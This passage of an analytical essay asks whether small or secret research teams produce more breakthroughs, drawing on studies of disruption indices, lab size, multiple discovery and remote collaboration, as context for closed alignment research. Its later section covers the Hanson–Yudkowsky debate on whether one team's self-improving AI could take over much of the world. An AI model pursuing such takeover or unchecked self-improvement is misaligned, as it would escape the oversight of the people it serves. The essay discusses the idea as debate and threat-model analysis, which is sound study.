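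Average 1D rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It rose in the health, life, physical and social sciences, and at every citation window Huang and Xie tried. The standard deviation of 1D across papers is about 0.15, so the rise is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, much larger than any difference Leibel and Bornmann found for D. However, a caption in Huang and Xie's supplement gives the rise as only 0.019, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the size of the effect is uncertain even on their own measure.

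### Recognizing breakthroughs

To show that 1D is the better measure, Huang and Xie checked how well each index picks out work that experts have honoured. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen honoured paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 means that every honoured paper scores higher than every ordinary one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

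| Honoured papers | Number scored | AUC of D | AUC of 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* Milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

D performs poorly, ranking *Science* magazine's breakthroughs below ordinary papers about three times out of four. But experts honour work for being important, and important work need not displace what came before. A high AUC shows that 1D finds important papers, but we would need further evidence to show that it finds disruptive ones.

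Huang and Xie also compared team sizes. Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. This counts against the picture of the lone genius, but a few huge teams can distort an average. In a set of 500 papers, a single paper with 1,000 authors would raise the average by about two. Huang and Xie do not give the median, which would be more informative. Their comparison also does not directly conflict with the 2019 finding that disruptive papers by three or fewer authors were unusually common among prize-winners. Both can be true if some prizes went to small teams that changed the direction of research and others to large teams that completed a difficult experiment.

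### The reply

Lin and colleagues replied within the same month, with Wu again among the authors. Their main example is the 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation in sodium. Another group had just produced a condensate in rubidium, and the sodium team extended that work by producing one more than a hundred times larger. In recent data the paper's D is −0.55, which fits this history, but its 1D is +0.61.

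The scores for individual references show why. The sodium paper scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper, which has more than 5,000 citations, and −0.04 against a parallel discovery in lithium, which has more than 2,000. But it scores +0.89 and +0.96 against two papers on earlier methods of trapping atoms, which have about 350 and 150 citations. Because 1D gives each reference equal weight, the high scores against the technical papers outweigh the negative score against the discovery that the team was building on.

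This applies to other papers too. Suppose N later papers cite a paper and C later papers cite a particular reference in it. The score against that reference is negative only if more than half of the N papers cite both, and at most C of them can. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper therefore cannot produce a negative score, however closely the paper follows it. The score is always at least 1 − 2C/N, so if a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100, the score against that reference is at least 0.8.

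Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, so a longer list usually has more obscure works, whose scores are close to +1 if the paper that lists them is well known. Lin and colleagues found that 1D rises with the number of references among papers with the same team size. Huang and Xie concede this in their supplement. They claim only to have removed the automatic penalty for long lists, and suggest that longer lists may contain different kinds of references. But if large teams cite more works, part of their advantage on 1D may come from their reference lists, just as part of small teams' advantage on D may.

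Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with a negative D, 106 had a positive 1D. If even half of the 107 are developmental, as D classifies them, then 1D almost never classifies a major developmental paper correctly.

Lin and colleagues also explained some of the difference in AUC. In their sample of Nobel-winning papers and 50,000 others, D had an AUC of 0.78 and 1D had 0.97. When they ignored D's sign and used only its distance from zero, its AUC rose to 0.89. Prize-winning papers are unusually common at both ends of the scale, and the developmental winners lower D's AUC in the signed test because they rank at the bottom. This does not explain the remaining gap between 0.89 and 0.97.

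Citation counts might explain why prize-winning papers have high 1D scores. The formula for the lowest possible score implies that papers cited far more often than the works they reference must have a high 1D, and prize-winning papers tend to have very many citations. Huang and Xie found that reference counts alone could not identify honoured papers, with AUCs between 0.31 and 0.65, but they report no such check for citation counts. Citation counts may also affect their result on team size, because papers by large teams attract more citations on average. Average 1D could then rise with team size even if large teams displaced no more earlier work than small ones.

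### What the reply leaves unanswered

Huang and Xie defined a second form of 1D that gives more weight to more-cited references. Lin and colleagues criticize only the equal-weight form, and their argument about obscure references is much weaker against the weighted one. For the four references in the sodium example, the plain average is about +0.31, but an average weighted by approximate citation counts is about −0.34. The paper's other references would raise the weighted figure, so its final sign is uncertain. Weighting would not always remove the problem. In the example with one famous reference and nine obscure ones, it lowers 1D from 0.69 to 0.13, which is still positive.

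Huang and Xie used the equal-weight form for all their results, so they can't rely on the weighted form yet. Nobody on either side has reported how the weighted score changes with team size.

Lin and colleagues also do not discuss the experiment in which Huang and Xie deleted references. They instead compare papers that already had the same number of references. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those by teams were more likely than those by single authors to be in the lowest 5% of D, especially if the team had ten or more members. This comparison avoids the problems of deletion and is good evidence that large teams produce more strongly developmental work, at least as D measures it.

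This result does not show that small teams produce more disruptive work, because large teams could be more common at both ends of the disruption scale. If 8% of large teams' papers fell in the lowest 5% of all papers and 6% fell in the highest 5%, while 3% of single authors' papers fell in each, large teams would be better at both developing and disrupting. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues would need to report the other end of the scale too.

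The two groups even disagree about whether D depends on the number of references. Lin and colleagues saw no consistent trend in 9.4 million journal articles from 1900 to 2015. The most likely explanation is that the groups looked at different papers. Huang and Xie included all kinds of publications with at least five recorded references, and the steep fall they found in D is mostly among papers with short reference lists. Editorials and incomplete records are most common among such papers, and restricting the data to journal articles, as Lin and colleagues did, should remove some of them. Huang and Xie also saw little trend beyond about 30 references. Neither group has tested this explanation by running its analysis on the other's sample.

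### Direction, size and cause

With D, a long citation window and comparisons within the same author's work, larger teams score slightly lower, but with 1D they score higher. Neither measure treats long and short reference lists neutrally, and the case that 1D measures disruption rather than importance is weak. The evidence that large teams do more developmental work is therefore better than the evidence that they do more disruptive work, but the 2019 result is not settled.

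The average effect of team size on D is too small to guide the choice of team size. Leibel and Bornmann's estimate amounts to roughly 0.0001 for each additional author, on a scale from −1 to +1. This is close to the 0.0002 in the 2017 draft of the original study, so the critics and the original authors disagree less about the size of the effect than their titles suggest.

A small average difference could still hide a larger one among the rare papers that open a new field. The 2019 comparison of the most disruptive 5% of papers matters most to somebody hoping for a breakthrough, but none of these later studies repeats it using papers with equal numbers of references.

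Both sides leave uncited papers out of their main comparisons, but a funder who backs single authors pays for those papers too. Huang and Xie found that 39% of single-author papers had no recorded citations, compared with 14.5% of papers by ten or more authors. Some uncited items are probably editorials or notes, but many must be research that nobody used.

D also may not identify breakthroughs. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, compared D with researchers' opinions of 1,214 of their own papers. The researchers, all at Norwegian institutions, called 27% of the papers groundbreaking, and these had slightly lower D scores on average than the rest. Researchers may overrate their own work, and the study's five-year window is probably too short. But the result fits earlier research, which found that only 11% of *Science* magazine's breakthroughs challenged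 the existing literature. Most breakthroughs answer a known question in a way that fits accepted theory, so even a perfect measure of disruption would miss them.

None of these studies shows that changing a team's size would change its results, since even papers by the same author may come from different kinds of project. Huang and Xie say that their results do not estimate the effect of adding an author. They also limit their conclusion to scientific publications, so it does not cover the 2019 results for patents and software, which have their own weaknesses.

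This weakens the claim that breakthroughs come from small teams, which seemed to have the most data behind it of any claim in the argument about closed alignment research. Advocates of small groups can still say that such groups sometimes make major discoveries, but they can't use D to show that a group of five is much more likely to make one than a group of ten, and their critics can't use 1D to show the opposite.

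Better measurement could settle part of the dispute fairly quickly. Researchers could ask specialists to read a random sample of important papers, with the authors' names removed, and judge whether each one displaced earlier work or extended it. They could then test which index best matches those judgments among papers with similar numbers of references and citations. The six sets of honoured papers cannot be used for this test because they do not distinguish disruptive winners from developmental ones. If an index matched the judgments well enough, the two groups could use it to compare teams of different sizes on the same data, including the most disruptive 5%.

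Someone would have to run an experiment to find out whether team size causes the difference. A funder could choose projects that two or eight people could reasonably do, assign team sizes by lottery, and count the projects that fail as well as those that produce papers. The funder would have to decide whether to give both kinds of team the same total budget or the same budget per person, since these test different things. If Lin and colleagues are right about slow recognition, the funder would also have to wait at least ten years for the answer.

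## What a team gains and loses by adding people

Teams have grown in almost every field, a finding that does not depend on the disputed disruption index. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Equipment costs cannot fully explain this growth, because mathematicians need very little equipment, yet the share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57% over the same period.

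Teams' papers also attract more citations. In science and engineering, the average team paper had 1.7 times as many citations as the average solo paper in 1955, and 2.1 times as many by 2000. The change was larger among the most-cited papers. In the 1950s, solo authors were more likely than teams to write a paper that nobody cited, but also more likely to write an exceptionally influential one. By the end of the century, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Self-citation explains little of the teams' advantage.

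These figures compare papers, but a funder pays for people and so also needs to compare output per person. If a paper by four authors has twice the citations of a solo paper, it has half as many per author. However, authors often divide their time among several papers, so counting authors overstates what each paper cost. Teams now write most highly cited papers, but four people may still achieve more on four separate projects than on one.

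### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, traced the growth of teams to how much each researcher must learn. Each generation has to learn from scratch, so as knowledge accumulates, researchers have more to study before they can add anything. They can study for longer, and over the 20th century the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their best-known work rose by six years. They can also learn a narrower subject, but then they need colleagues who know the rest.

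Jones uses the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. The project fell behind until Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person in the world who did know how, joined them.

In Jones's model, all knowledge lies on a circle of length 1. An inventor learns a stretch of length b, which takes b × D units of learning, where D is the depth of knowledge at each point. Ideas arrive at random, and each needs expertise over a stretch of length k. An inventor can carry out an idea alone if k is no greater than b, and otherwise needs partners. If a person can learn one unit, then when D is 2 they cover half the circle, and an idea that spans 90% of it needs two people. When D is 5, each person covers a fifth, and the same idea needs five people. In the full model, people also choose to study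 more over time, so the number of people needed rises less than in this example.

Jones tested the model with patent records and the ages of 55,000 inventors. Each decade, inventors' age at their first patent rose by 0.6 years, a measure of specialization rose by 6%, and the size of American teams rose by 17%. Teams were also larger in fields where each patent rested on more earlier knowledge. These results fit the theory, though cheaper communication and changing customs about who counts as an author could also have made teams grow.

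The model explains why people need colleagues but not why a team might become too large, because it assumes that teams form instantly and at no cost. It also allows D to fall, since a new theory can replace or simplify older ones and leave the next generation with less to learn. MIRI hoped that deconfusion would do this for alignment. A few people can plausibly master a field that is very young or newly simplified, but this becomes harder as results accumulate.

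A closed group must include the specialists it needs. Intel's microprocessor team could bring in Faggin because his skill was known and Intel could hire him. A group that doesn't know whom it needs, or can't describe its problem to outsiders, is less likely to find that person.

### Lone inventors

In 2010 Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming studied more than half a million patented inventions, judging each by how often later patents cited it. They found that lone inventors produced fewer breakthroughs than teams and more inventions of very little influence, especially if they did not belong to an organisation. This is evidence against the idea that lone inventors fail more often but also produce more breakthroughs because nobody talks them out of strange ideas. Singh and Fleming argued that collaborators do better because they have more ideas to combine and are better at weeding out bad ones.

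The teams' advantage came partly from their members' varied technical experience and partly from the number of people those members had worked with outside the team. A closed group can hire for varied experience, but it will find outside collaborators harder to keep because it cannot discuss its current work with them.

*Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* limits this result to certain kinds of work. In patents from 1985 to 2009, lone inventors were again less likely to produce breakthroughs in technology. They had no disadvantage in design patents, which protect a product's appearance, possibly because a design is hard to split among several people. Among technology patents, lone inventors also did relatively better when an invention was hard to divide, because teams then spent more effort on coordination.

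This supports Soares's view that extra people add little to work that they cannot divide. But lone inventors also gained more than teams did from past collaboration, and with that experience they could outperform teams on inventions of this kind. Every inventor in the data also disclosed the result in a patent, so the finding is better evidence for a period of independent work, like Grothendieck's, than for secrecy.

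### Laboratory size

Members of a laboratory, unlike the team behind a single paper, may work on several projects at once. For *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker emailed 2,849 British academics in biology and got usable answers from 398 who ran their own groups. The average group had about seven members, including its head, and published 22 papers in five years. A group twice as large published about 48% more papers, close to the 41% expected if output grew as the square root of headcount. Its papers each received only about 9% more citations a year.

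In Cook and colleagues' data, output per person fell as groups grew because the head's contribution was spread over more people. The data fitted a straight line, with the head accounting for about ten papers over five years and each additional member for about 1.9, in large groups as well as small ones. They found no sign that large groups waste time coordinating.

Small groups therefore did well in this study largely because dividing the same number of people into more groups requires more group heads. A funder can copy this only if it can find enough people able to lead, and Cook and colleagues expected the average quality of heads to fall as more were recruited. They favoured adding heads over enlarging groups unless other members cost less than a fifth as much as a head.

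*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) examined grant size rather than team size, using data on 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. By most measures, researchers with larger grants had more influence, but grant size explained at most 28% of the differences in influence, and influence usually grew no faster than funding.

Their most useful comparison is between one researcher with twice the average grant and two researchers with average grants. The better-funded researcher's top paper should attract 58% more citations than the top paper of one researcher with an average grant. But funding two researchers gives the funder two chances, and the better of their top papers usually had more citations than the better-funded researcher's, which received 14% fewer. The pair also produced 20% more highly cited papers.

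A second chance was worth so much because researchers with similar funding had very different results, and funders were poor at predicting who would succeed. Researchers whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more afterwards. These results support Evans's advice to make many small bets, but they are weaker evidence about team size, because a researcher might spend a larger grant on equipment, and Fortin and Currie had no record of money from most other sources.

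Research elsewhere is more mixed. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviewed 51 studies, of which 15 found that output grew faster than size and nine that it grew more slowly. The rest were mixed, unclear or found no effect of scale. But nine of the 15 favourable studies looked at whole universities or institutes. Of the 13 studies of single research teams, three found increasing returns to size, three diminishing and three constant. Two found that productivity rose with size and then fell, and two were mixed or unclear. Perhaps large institutions help by giving many modest-sized groups shared equipment and knowledgeable colleagues nearby. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* describes a common finding that groups need about five to eight members to work well, with no conclusive evidence of economies of scale.

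Small teams can also use machines they cannot afford to own, by competing for time at synchrotrons and other large research facilities. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 273,109 papers from 76 such facilities. Visitors produced more novel papers when the facility's own scientists were co-authors, especially when those scientists shared the leadership. For visitors who already knew the facility well, only shared leadership helped. A team that hides its ideas from its hosts would have to give up this help.

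### Five small teams or one large one

Suppose, for illustration, that a team's output grows as the square root of its headcount. One team of 25 would then produce √25, or 5 units, while five teams of five would produce 5 × √5, or about 11.2 units in total. Dividing the same people into small teams would more than double their output.

But this assumes that the small teams produce different things. If they keep their results secret from one another and half of their combined output repeats another team's work, only 5.6 units remain, barely more than the single large team produces. If more than 55% is duplication, the large team produces more.

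The two relationships that Cook and colleagues fitted to their data leave less room for duplication:

| How output grows with headcount | One team of 25 | Five teams of five | Duplication that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 5 units | 11.2 units | 55% |
| Cook and colleagues' curve | 6.3 units | 12.5 units | 50% |
| Cook and colleagues' straight line | 56 papers | 89 papers | 37% |

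The straight line may be the best guide because it separates the head's contribution from everyone else's. If it is right, secret teams lose their whole advantage before two-fifths of their work is duplication.

The five teams can avoid this and keep most of the gain, without publishing anything, by sharing results within a limited circle. The example leaves out other drawbacks of keeping results from the public. It also treats duplicated work as worthless, although repeating a result helps check it. The share of work that secret teams would duplicate depends on how often separate groups make the same discovery.

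### A small group in one room

Teams of the same size can work very differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used 89,575 published statements of who did what on a paper to calculate the share of authors who led the work, for example by conceiving, supervising or writing it. A team of ten scores 0.1 if one person leads and 1 if everyone does. They then trained a model to estimate this share for 16.4 million papers.

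Flat teams, in which many members lead, combined topics in more unusual ways and scored higher on the disruption index. Their papers had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. The pattern remained when Xu and colleagues controlled for team size and compared work by the same person. The result about topic combinations is more reliable than the disruption result because it does not depend on the index.

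Small teams tend to be flatter, so some of their apparent advantage may come from shared leadership rather than size. If so, an organisation could get part of the benefit without dismissing anyone, by letting junior members help choose and design the research. But Xu and colleagues could not establish cause and effect, and a project with a settled plan may need fewer leaders.

The distance between team members also matters, though perhaps less than it used to. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several cities, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. As the distance between members grew from zero to more than 600 km, the share of papers with a disruption score above zero fell from 28% to 22%, and the share of patents fell from 67% to 55%. Most of the gap disappeared after they controlled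 for field, period, team size and differences between authors. For papers, it shrank to about one percentage point (20.4% against 19.5%).

When the same scientists moved from a local team to a remote one, the share who helped conceive the research fell from 63% to 51%, while the share who performed experiments hardly changed. Little-known and famous authors were also less likely to develop an idea together in remote teams. It seems easier to divide up an agreed plan at a distance than to work out a vague idea.

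*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) followed teams whose members had worked at one institution and then separated. Over the full period, 1961 to 2020, separation lowered the chance of disruptive work by about two percentage points, from a base of roughly 10%. In the 2010s this effect faded and then became a small benefit. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better tools for remote work, and they found that separation did less harm where broadband was better. But papers from the 2010s also had less time to be cited, and too short a citation window can reverse results of this kind, as it did in the dispute over team size.

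The link between beginners and disruptive research may be awkward for small closed groups. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, studied 29 million papers and found that teams with a larger share of beginners, meaning authors who had never published before, scored as more disruptive in all 19 disciplines and in every decade from the 1940s on. These teams also cited less popular work and combined sources from journals that rarely appear together. The correlation with disruption was only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in disruption between papers.

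The association was strongest in large teams. Large teams of mostly beginners scored nearly as high as small teams, so in these data beginners partly offset the disadvantage of size.

The findings on flat and local teams give modest support for putting a small group in one room. The two studies of distance measured whether people shared a city or an institution, not a room. The finding on beginners counts against a group that rarely changes its members, because nobody stays a beginner for long. A closed group can keep recruiting, but it has to attract people who haven't been able to read its work.

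### AI agents as team members

AI may now let a few people do the work of many. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the long decline of solo authorship stopped or reversed around 2022 in 23 of 26 fields. The change was greatest where researchers can delegate writing, coding and statistics to a model. *Return of the solo author* (2026) uses solo-authored papers to examine which parts of scientific work AI can replace, since a solo author has no credited human colleague to do those parts.

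Not all teams are shrinking, and *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites mixed evidence on how AI affects team size. After ChatGPT appeared, teams became smaller among authors who are not native English speakers, which suggests that some co-authors had mainly helped with the writing. But AI-related resources have moved towards larger teams, perhaps because those teams have more data, money and expertise to use with AI. Researchers might also add more names to each paper as papers become easier to produce.

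These studies looked at people using AI as an assistant. None of them measured autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, so they may understate how much a small group can now do. They also did not check whether the results were correct.

Whether AI replaces specialists or only labour depends largely on whether the group can check the AI's answers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an experiment in which consultants with access to a model completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work when the tasks were within the model's abilities. On a task just beyond those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without the model. Models can do far more now, but users still need a way to notice when a model is wrong.

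In Jones's terms, an AI system lets one person work across a much wider range of knowledge. If a computer can check the result, as it can with a formal proof, that person may not need a specialist. If only an expert would spot the mistake, the group still needs the expert's judgment, even when AI does nearly all the work. But it may need that expert for a few hours instead of three years, so a small permanent team could use many occasional advisers. This is easier for an open group than for a closed one.

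Cheap AI agents could also reverse Cook and colleagues' advice to funders. They recommended funding more laboratory heads because assistants were too expensive, but an agent may cost far less than a fifth of a head's salary. A few leaders who each direct many agents might then be the best use of the money. This assumes that the hundredth agent adds as much as the first, which their study couldn't test because its largest group had 31 members, all human.

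If agents all run on one model, they also add less variety than the same number of people, because they are likely to share the model's mistakes. A study of 41 million papers, also described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, linked AI use to more papers and citations but a narrower range of topics and less engagement from later researchers. A closed group that replaces colleagues with agents may have plenty of labour but still miss what a person with a different background would notice.

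Other groups can use the same AI tools, so a closed group gains less relative to them than in absolute terms. The tools may also reduce the number of newcomers. Junior researchers often enter a field by doing the coding and data analysis that leaders can now give to AI, and a group that stops hiring them will have fewer people to lead it later.

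## Whether discoveries come from a few groups or from many

A field can consist entirely of small teams without any one of them making a large share of its discoveries. Suppose each of 1,000 four-person teams has a 0.5% chance of making a breakthrough in any year. The field will average five breakthroughs a year, but a funder who backs a single team will wait an average of 200 years for one. Invention is concentrated when one group, whatever its size, makes a large share of the discoveries. Bell Labs, which employed thousands of people, came close to this in electronics in the 1940s and 1950s.

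The argument for closed alignment work depends on discoveries coming from only a few groups, because keeping a result secret gains little time if several other groups are about to find it. Sociologists have studied how often this happens for a century by counting multiple discoveries, which are those made independently by two or more people or groups.

### Counting multiple discoveries

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, mostly at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists, and does not depend on any one inventor.

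By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found more than 260 cases of people independently making the same discovery. He proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, who left many of his results unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. But Merton's claim is hard to test, because once someone publishes a discovery, others stop looking for it.

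Merton thought that discoveries depend on what people do. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), he pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many others tried. A funder who cuts "wasteful duplication" by awarding only one grant may therefore lose the discovery altogether. Merton also thought that a genius's discoveries would eventually have been made without that person, but by a large number of lesser scientists between them.

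The law professor Mark Lemley extended the argument to major technologies in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011, published in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2012). Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day, and seven other inventors worked on steamboats before or alongside Robert Fulton. Lemley also cited evidence that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against people who developed the invention independently rather than copying it.

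Lemley drew on the economic historian Joel Mokyr to explain why multiple invention is so common. When people guard knowledge closely, few others know enough to invent anything, so inventions are rare and so are duplicates. Duplicates become common when many people can draw on the same public knowledge. If a single group stops publishing, they remain almost as common. If most of a field stopped publishing, each secret would last longer, but the field would make fewer discoveries.

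### What counts as the same discovery

Howells and Katznelson replied to Lemley on the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2011) that he was much too loose in judging inventions to be the same. They checked four of his 33 cases and rejected all four. James Watt, for instance, patented a particular improvement to the steam engine, and a court upheld his patent even though his opponents cited earlier ones. They argued that people who were "experimenting along similar lines" had not invented the same thing. Unless they chose the four cases at random, the result is weak evidence about the other 29, but it shows how much the count depends on the definition of "the same invention".

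Their strict definition suits patent law better than it suits decisions about secrecy. A rival does not need to reproduce a hidden result exactly if another method does the same job. Lemley reports that Watt's patents drove other inventors to try different kinds of steam engine, and that one of these made steam engines practical. A group deciding whether to withhold a result should ask how soon someone else will be able to achieve the same thing by any method.

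Lists of famous cases cannot show how common multiple discovery is, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathered studies that try to measure the rate:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance for a whole project is about 2.5%.
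- In structural biology, researchers deposit their models of proteins in a database before publication, so a later study could see unpublished work too. It found that more than one team had independently worked out 2.9% of the proteins.
- From 1998 to 2014 the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Even if every one was a true case of multiple invention, that is only about 0.02% of the patents granted on applications from a similar period.

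The patent figure probably greatly underestimates how often people have the same idea, since an inventor who hears of a rival's patent may give up without applying. Clancy's rough upper estimate, based on applications the patent office rejected as not new, is that people reinvent about 8% of patented inventions within a decade.

If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is between 54% and 67%. An ordinary result could therefore stay secret for a long time, but ordinary results are not the ones people most want to hide.

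Important problems attract more competitors. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. To illustrate the possible effect, Clancy supposes that important ideas have a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, which would leave only 12% undiscovered after 20 years.

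Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) supports this for major inventions. He took about 190 from a Wikipedia timeline covering 1800 to 1970 and looked for independent attempts at each. He found multiple efforts of some kind for 105 of them (55%), and more than one success or near-success for 72 (38%). The rate varied little between mechanical, chemical, electrical and medical inventions. Historians have probably searched hardest for the rivals of famous inventors, so some of the difference from Clancy's figures may reflect better records.

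Potter's count also doesn't measure how far apart the efforts were, and people with the same idea can be decades apart in making it useful. He included the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed for its own patent. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working device with the materials of his time.

Clancy thinks that progress is most fragile when nobody can tell in advance that an idea will matter. Few people work on such ideas, so if one person drops the idea, a replacement may not appear for decades. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems, largely without his knowledge.

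Soares was right that hiding an odd idea gains more time than hiding an obvious one, because other people are less likely to find it. But other alignment researchers are also less likely to find it, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to protect alignment by keeping odd ideas secret.

### When a leading scientist dies

If discoveries were inevitable, losing one scientist would make little difference. The economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues tested this using the early deaths of leading life scientists, because the causes of these deaths are mostly unrelated to how the scientists' fields are doing.

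In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the co-authors of 112 eminent scientists who died unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was greatest for co-authors whose ideas were close to the dead scientist's, and depended less on whether the two had worked in the same place. So individuals do matter, and their colleagues seem to rely on them more for ideas than for extra labour.

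*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how the deaths of 452 star scientists affected their specialties. The stars' former collaborators published much less in those specialties afterwards, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while he or she was alive.

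Together, the studies fit Merton's view better than either extreme. A leading scientist is hard for colleagues to replace, but other people keep the field moving, often in a new direction. The findings are also a reason not to let even a very good group dominate a small field, because its success may discourage people with different ideas.

This evidence is less informative about secrecy, because the scientists who died had published their work and the newcomers could read it. If a closed group breaks up, outsiders lose its past results as well as its future ones.

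### A few large insights or many small ones

In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single team could get far enough ahead in AI to take over much of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which builds tools for improving its own tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, yet his team did not become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding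 in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what would be new about AI. Engelbart's tools could not redesign his brain, and scientists still have the same kind of brain as the people who invented farming, so each discovery has helped with the next only indirectly. An AI that could rewrite itself would use each improvement to become better at finding improvements. He argued that this process would stall below some level of ability, and that above it the AI's abilities would rise sharply.

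By 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky had narrowed their dispute to how "chunky", in Hanson's word, the undiscovered insights about thinking are. *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, lists the arguments. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans completely dominate chimpanzees despite being close relatives, which suggests that a modest change in brain design can have enormous effects. Hanson replied that humans won because language let them accumulate one another's discoveries. On his account, even the strongest example of a sudden advantage came from better sharing.

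Yudkowsky therefore expected the first group to reach an intelligence explosion to gain control of a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did, while Hanson expected AI's abilities to come mainly from huge stores of knowledge and computing power, with many firms contributing and none getting very far ahead.

In a later post on Overcoming Bias, written after AI programs had made rapid progress at the board game Go, Hanson accepted that secrecy can work for a firm, since a small secret team can often improve one product. But he argued that a large nation would hurt itself badly if it stopped exchanging ideas with others, because it needs so many kinds of innovation. He thought human-level AI would be like a nation in this respect, since it must be competent at almost everything. He asked those who disagreed for data on software projects in which small, secretive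 teams had produced unusually general advances.

AI progress up to late 2026 has favoured Hanson's view of how concentrated the field would be. No team has a large lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best openly available models, from China, are some months behind. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* attributed to Yudkowsky the view that a group as small as MIRI might beat Google to human-level AI. The leading developers are large organisations with enormous computing budgets, which counts against that view.

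The record is mixed on the size of the insights. Eight researchers developed the transformer, and the same basic design now handles text, images and protein structures. That is a more general advance than one would expect from Hanson's account of software. He also had hopes for Cyc, a project in which people entered knowledge by hand, while the systems that succeeded learned theirs from data. But getting from the transformer to anything like today's models took vast amounts of data and computing power, and many smaller improvements.

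Google's researchers published the transformer, so it gave them no lasting lead. Even an unpublished method may not stay exclusive for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but withheld the details of the training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that achieved comparable results. OpenAI had probably had its method for some time before the release, so its lead was probably longer than four months. DeepSeek also had the advantage of knowing that the approach worked.

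Nobody has fully tested Yudkowsky's central claim. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so the feedback he described has begun. So far, it is happening at several rival companies at once, and people are directing it. If one company's AI became able to do the research by itself, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, and the past decade would then be a poor guide to what happens next.

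Hanson's advice conflicts with the case for closed groups. He wrote that people who fear domination by one competitor should encourage the things that keep any competitor from getting far ahead, including information leaks and shared standards. Secrecy in alignment research does not have to help any company pull ahead, but a group that develops AI and hides its methods, as Safe Superintelligence does, makes a large lead more likely if it succeeds.

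### How long a closed lead lasts

Cryptography offers unusually good evidence about closed leads, because government agencies later revealed when they had made some important discoveries.

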